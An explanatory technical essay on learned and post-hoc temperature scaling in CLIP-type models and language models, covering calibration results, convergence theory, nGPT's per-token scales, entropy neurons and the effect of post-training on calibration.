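Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of several open CLIP-type models in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. They multiplied the cosines by 100 and fitted a post-hoc T in two ways, either once on ImageNet for use on every task or separately on labelled examples from each task. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over three datasets. The ViT models are vision transformers, B, L and H mark increasing size, and the training set names give the approximate number of image-caption pairs.

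| Model | Training data | Uncorrected | T from ImageNet | T from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Levine and colleagues plot the best temperatures for two models, with T about 1.55 for one and 1.35 for the other. Both models were therefore overconfident, and their best β was about 65 and 74 instead of 100. Each model's best T was nearly the same on datasets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes, which supports the argument that the number of labels alone matters little. Still, for every model, fitting T on the task itself gave a lower ECE than using the T fitted on ImageNet.

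The two models trained on small datasets were by far the worst calibrated. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since a small dataset is easier to memorise, but these models also have a different architecture. Levine and colleagues' formula may also contribute, because it uses the factor of 100 for every model. If either of these two models had finished training with a β below 100, part of its error would come from this factor rather than from its learned value.

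*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports the opposite error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, zero-shot CLIP's ECE improved near T = 0.5 and worsened quickly as T rose, so that model was underconfident. If its logits included the usual factor of 100, its best β was about 200, twice the cap. Different weights or label wording could explain the disagreement. The best values range from 65 to 200, so we can't say whether contrastive training generally makes β too high or too low for classification.

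CLIP's cosines seem to be a good basis for probabilities. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) fitted a temperature for each of many models on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the other half. After this fit, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including CLIP models trained further on labelled images. The fitted temperatures also carried over to other data. On ImageNet-A, a harder set of photographs, they lowered the calibration error of the CLIP models but did not clearly help the others. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in a broader evaluation. These results are evidence for CLIP's features but not for its learned temperature, which the fitted temperature replaced.

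### Fixing the scale in further training

Engineers often continue to train CLIP on new data, and can then compare a learned temperature with a fixed one. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) tried several temperatures for this. At T = 0.07, OpenAI's starting value, zero-shot accuracy fell by 3.92 points, and accuracy at finding the right caption for a photograph fell by 9.00. With β between 50 and 200, accuracy improved and stayed between 62.36% and 62.90%. At T = 0.01, learning the temperature and fixing it gave results within 0.05 of each other.

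The temperature has to be roughly right for CLIP's existing features, but learning it brings almost no benefit when the model is trained further. The features have adapted to a β of about 100. If β drops to 14, the probabilities become much flatter, the loss is high even for images the model matches correctly, and training changes features that were already good. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* also found that starting above T = 0.01 made further training worse. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether learning T improves calibration.

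### Where a contrastive temperature converges

Recent theory suggests that without a cap on the scale, T would often fall toward zero. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, study a softmax loss like CLIP's with a trainable T. They assume that the two networks can represent any function and can map matching items to the same vector while keeping all the information the items share. Under these assumptions, lowering T lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero.

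The main experiment replaced images and captions with pairs of random 20-number lists that had only two numbers in common. The learned temperature T still converged towards zero, because two shared numbers, known exactly, are enough to identify a list's partner in any batch. But the partner's other 18 numbers can't be predicted from the first list. T therefore reflects how easily the network can match pairs, not how uncertain we remain about one half of a pair after seeing the other.

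Bangachev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for SigLIP's loss, which can approach zero only if every matching pair has a cosine at least as high as every mismatched pair's and β grows without limit. With the best b, the loss falls roughly as exp(−βm), where the margin m is half the gap between the lowest matching cosine and the highest mismatched one. This is the contrastive version of the result for separable data.

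The formula also helps explain why the learned scales are so large. Bangachev and colleagues measured the margins of eight SigLIP models on ImageNet and found values between 0.010 and 0.014. They left out the 5% of matching pairs with the lowest cosines and the 5% of mismatched pairs with the highest. At a margin of 0.012, β has to rise by about 83 to divide the loss by 2.7. Models with longer vectors tended to have larger margins, so vector length can also influence the scale a model needs.

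Real captions are noisier than the theory assumes, but not all noise limits β. Suppose two photographs in a CLIP batch have identical captions. The model can never be more than 50% sure which caption belongs to which photograph. Yet the two captions tie for the highest logit, so by the gradient condition this example still pushes β up slightly. β falls only when wrong captions score sufficiently far above the right one. It could therefore keep rising even though the uncertainty between identical captions can never go away.

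A trainable temperature also affects the features. In CLIP-type models, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, which is called the modality gap. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) analyses training with infinitely small steps and proves that with a learned temperature the gap closes so slowly that closing it would take impractically long. A likely reason is that raising β lowers the loss without bringing images and texts any closer together. Bangachev and colleagues show that in SigLIP a gap is compatible with zero loss, so the loss does not force it to close. In both cases, the cosine between a matching image and text can stay as low as 0.1, and the model then needs a large β to turn small differences between cosines into confident predictions.

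### The hidden temperature of a language model

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it predicts the next token, a word or word fragment, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Many language-model programs let users set a temperature for generating text. This temperature is not learned. As Mattei and Loureiro note, users typically adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied.

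Most language models have no trainable temperature, but their last two steps do the same job. The first is a normalisation layer. In its usual form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the final vector x, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The second step multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights W, so that, leaving out constants,

z = W(γ ⊙ x̂)

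Here x̂ is the vector after the division, γ is the list of learned numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Doubling γ and halving W doesn't change the output, so γ has no more meaning by itself than the temperature of an ordinary classifier. The division gives x̂ the same length for every token, so the model can become more confident about a particular token only by changing the final vector's direction. An ordinary image classifier can also do so by lengthening the vector.

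*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a research model that normalises all its vectors to length 1, including the final vector and the output vector of every token. The logits are then cosines, and without a scale, no token in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's (50,257 tokens) could get a probability above 0.0002. The model therefore has an explicit, trainable scale for each token in the vocabulary.

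Unlike a temperature, these scales can change the predicted token. A token with a cosine of 0.50 and a scale of 20 gets a logit of 10, but one with a cosine of 0.45 and a scale of 24 gets 10.8. The average of the scales works like β, and Loshchilov and colleagues describe the learned values mainly by that average. When they used a single learned scale for the whole vocabulary and also fixed the model's other scaling factors, accuracy fell only slightly. One global temperature therefore probably accounts for most of the scales' effect.

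They also chose how fast the scales can move. The program stores each scale as a small number, initially 1/√d, and multiplies it by √d when calculating the logits, where d is the vector length. With d = 1,024, the multiplier is 32, so the actual scale moves 32 times as far in each step as the stored number. If the optimiser moves a parameter by at most about 0.001 per step, raising the scale from 1 to 15 takes at least 14,000 steps without the multiplier but only about 440 with it. Scott and colleagues instead slowed β down for their image classifiers, so there is no standard speed.

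nGPT reached the same validation loss as an ordinary model in a tenth of the training steps when the texts were 4,000 tokens long. Loshchilov and colleagues normalised the whole network, however, so this speed-up is not evidence for the learned scale in particular. In *Training nGPT* (2026), Loshchilov and Ginsburg extend the design to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

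### Neurons that change confidence

Ordinary language models also learn something close to a per-input temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", a few neurons in the last layer that have very large output weights but barely affect any logit directly. The paper reports them in several families of models, including GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2.

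These neurons work through the normalisation layer. In GPT-2 Small, the final vector has 768 entries, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no influence on the logits, because the output weights map them to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the final vector longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. The part that affects the logits therefore shrinks, and all the logits shrink in proportion, as they do when T rises.

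The size of the effect follows from the Pythagorean theorem. If the useful part of the vector has length 1 and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it, the total length is 1.41. The logits shrink by that factor, so the effective temperature is 1.41. To double the temperature, the added part has to be 1.73 times as long as the useful part.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it does. They fixed each neuron at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. In LLaMA 2, switching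 off entropy neurons changed the spread of the probabilities but rarely changed the predicted token.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" to follow the fragment "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss.

The neuron's effect is particularly large on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens, then the same 100 again. The model predicts the second copy with high confidence because it can look up what came next in the first. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. Capping two other entropy neurons the same way slightly increased the entropy, so not all of these neurons lower confidence.

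Stolfo and colleagues also found part of what activates the strongest neuron. Induction heads are components of the model that detect when a passage is repeating. When they disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activity on the second copy of a passage dropped almost to its level on the first. In this case, the effective temperature responds to repetition, where the model would otherwise be too confident, so it doesn't have to come from a general estimate of what the model knows.

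A second group, the token frequency neurons, shifts each token's predicted probability towards or away from its overall frequency. This also changes confidence, but it is not a temperature, because it favours some tokens over others.

Joy and colleagues had predicted that a temperature learned jointly for each input would make a network confident everywhere. The entropy neurons are a partial counterexample, since they emerged from ordinary training without any held-out data. This is probably because language models make many mistakes during training, which an input-dependent temperature can learn from. Many different words can follow most phrases, so even a very good model often gives its highest probability to the wrong one. Stolfo and colleagues' ablations show that these neurons control confidence, but they don't show how well calibrated the result is, because the study measured entropy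 and loss rather than calibration error.

### Pretraining on data seen about once

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, developers often use most of the text only once or a few times. This is close to the case in which the model sees each example only once, so its training data are in effect held out. CLIP is a less clear case because OpenAI trained it for 32 passes through the data, although each pass mixed the captions into new batches.

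On that reasoning, pretrained language models should need little correction. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the probability of each token, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the model's answers to questions are right. They cite Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), who found pretrained models fairly well calibrated in both senses. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, made calibration worse, as did having the model reason at length before answering. OpenAI had similarly reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

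These findings fit the prediction, but they don't prove that seeing the data only once is the cause. Frequent mistakes in training would also keep the scale at a sensible value, even if some of the data were repeated. The argument also covers only the average over all the pretraining text. A model could be well calibrated on that average and still be overconfident on exam questions, so the argument doesn't imply good calibration on questions.

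The decline after reinforcement learning can happen without overfitting, because the goal of training is different. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question by choosing among four options, which are right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model reports exactly these probabilities. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is highest if the model always picks the first option, which makes it 100% confident but right only 60% of the time.

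Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. In its standard form, the best new probability for each option is proportional to

p · exp(r / λ)

where p is the old probability, r the average reward for choosing that option, and λ the strength of the penalty. If the pretrained model was calibrated and λ is 0.1, the first option gets 99.2%. A temperature can't fully undo this. Restoring the original ratio between the first and second options takes a T of 4.6, but restoring the ratio between the second and third takes a T of 2.4.

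*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of a post-trained model, Llama-8B-Instruct, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 18.3%. A version of Platt's sigmoid, fitted on other questions, lowered this to 9.0%. The paper did not test the pretrained version, so we can't tell how much of the 18.3% came from post-training.

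The correction may also account for part of the remaining 9.0%. As Hao and colleagues describe it, the sigmoid uses the raw logit of the chosen answer rather than its lead over the alternatives. Adding 5 to all four logits would therefore change the corrected confidence but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. A temperature fitted to the four options would not have this problem.

### A temperature for each token

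nGPT learns a scale for each token in the vocabulary and uses the same scale wherever that token appears. Some developers instead add an explicit temperature to a language model for every position in the text.

Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced adaptive temperature scaling to improve calibration. The method takes a post-trained language model and adds a small module that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal features. Mattei and Loureiro list it among the methods that calibrate language models after training with separate data. It is therefore closer to the per-input module of Joy and colleagues than to a temperature learned jointly with the model.

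To improve generated text, AutoDeco (2025) adds outputs to a language model that predict, for each token, a temperature and a cut-off for discarding unlikely tokens. These replace the settings that users otherwise choose by hand. The temperature that produces the best text need not give calibrated probabilities. In a calculation, it can help to pick the most probable digit every time, even if that digit is right only 70% of the time. A higher temperature can make a story more varied, even if the model's original probabilities were accurate. A low predicted temperature in such a system therefore means that sharper sampling works well at that point, not that the model's answer is likely to be correct.

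### Separating the temperature from the rest of training

Once a model is trained, researchers can read its β, measure its calibration on a particular task and fit a post-hoc T. For CLIP, dividing the learned β of 100 by this T gives the β that would have suited the task, so T measures how far off the learned value was. Researchers can also use ablation to find which parts of a network raise or lower its confidence.

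None of this shows what would have happened with a fixed β. The model would have learned different features, as Kobayashi's networks did with different fixed scales, and no post-hoc fit can recreate them. Comparing CLIP with an ordinary image classifier doesn't isolate the effect of learning β, because the two also differ in their data, their loss and the way they represent classes. The open models that Levine and colleagues tested differ in size, architecture and training data. Even a pretrained language model and its post-trained version differ in objective and data, and neither has an explicit temperature.

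Training several CLIP models from the same starting weights on the same batches would directly test whether learning β affects only the final scale or also the cosines. One model would have a fixed β of 100, one a learned β with the usual cap, and one a learned β with a much higher cap. The test would compare their NLL before and after post-hoc scaling. The models could be much smaller than OpenAI's largest vision transformer, which took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* already compares fixed and learned temperatures, and measuring calibration in the same runs would take very little extra work.
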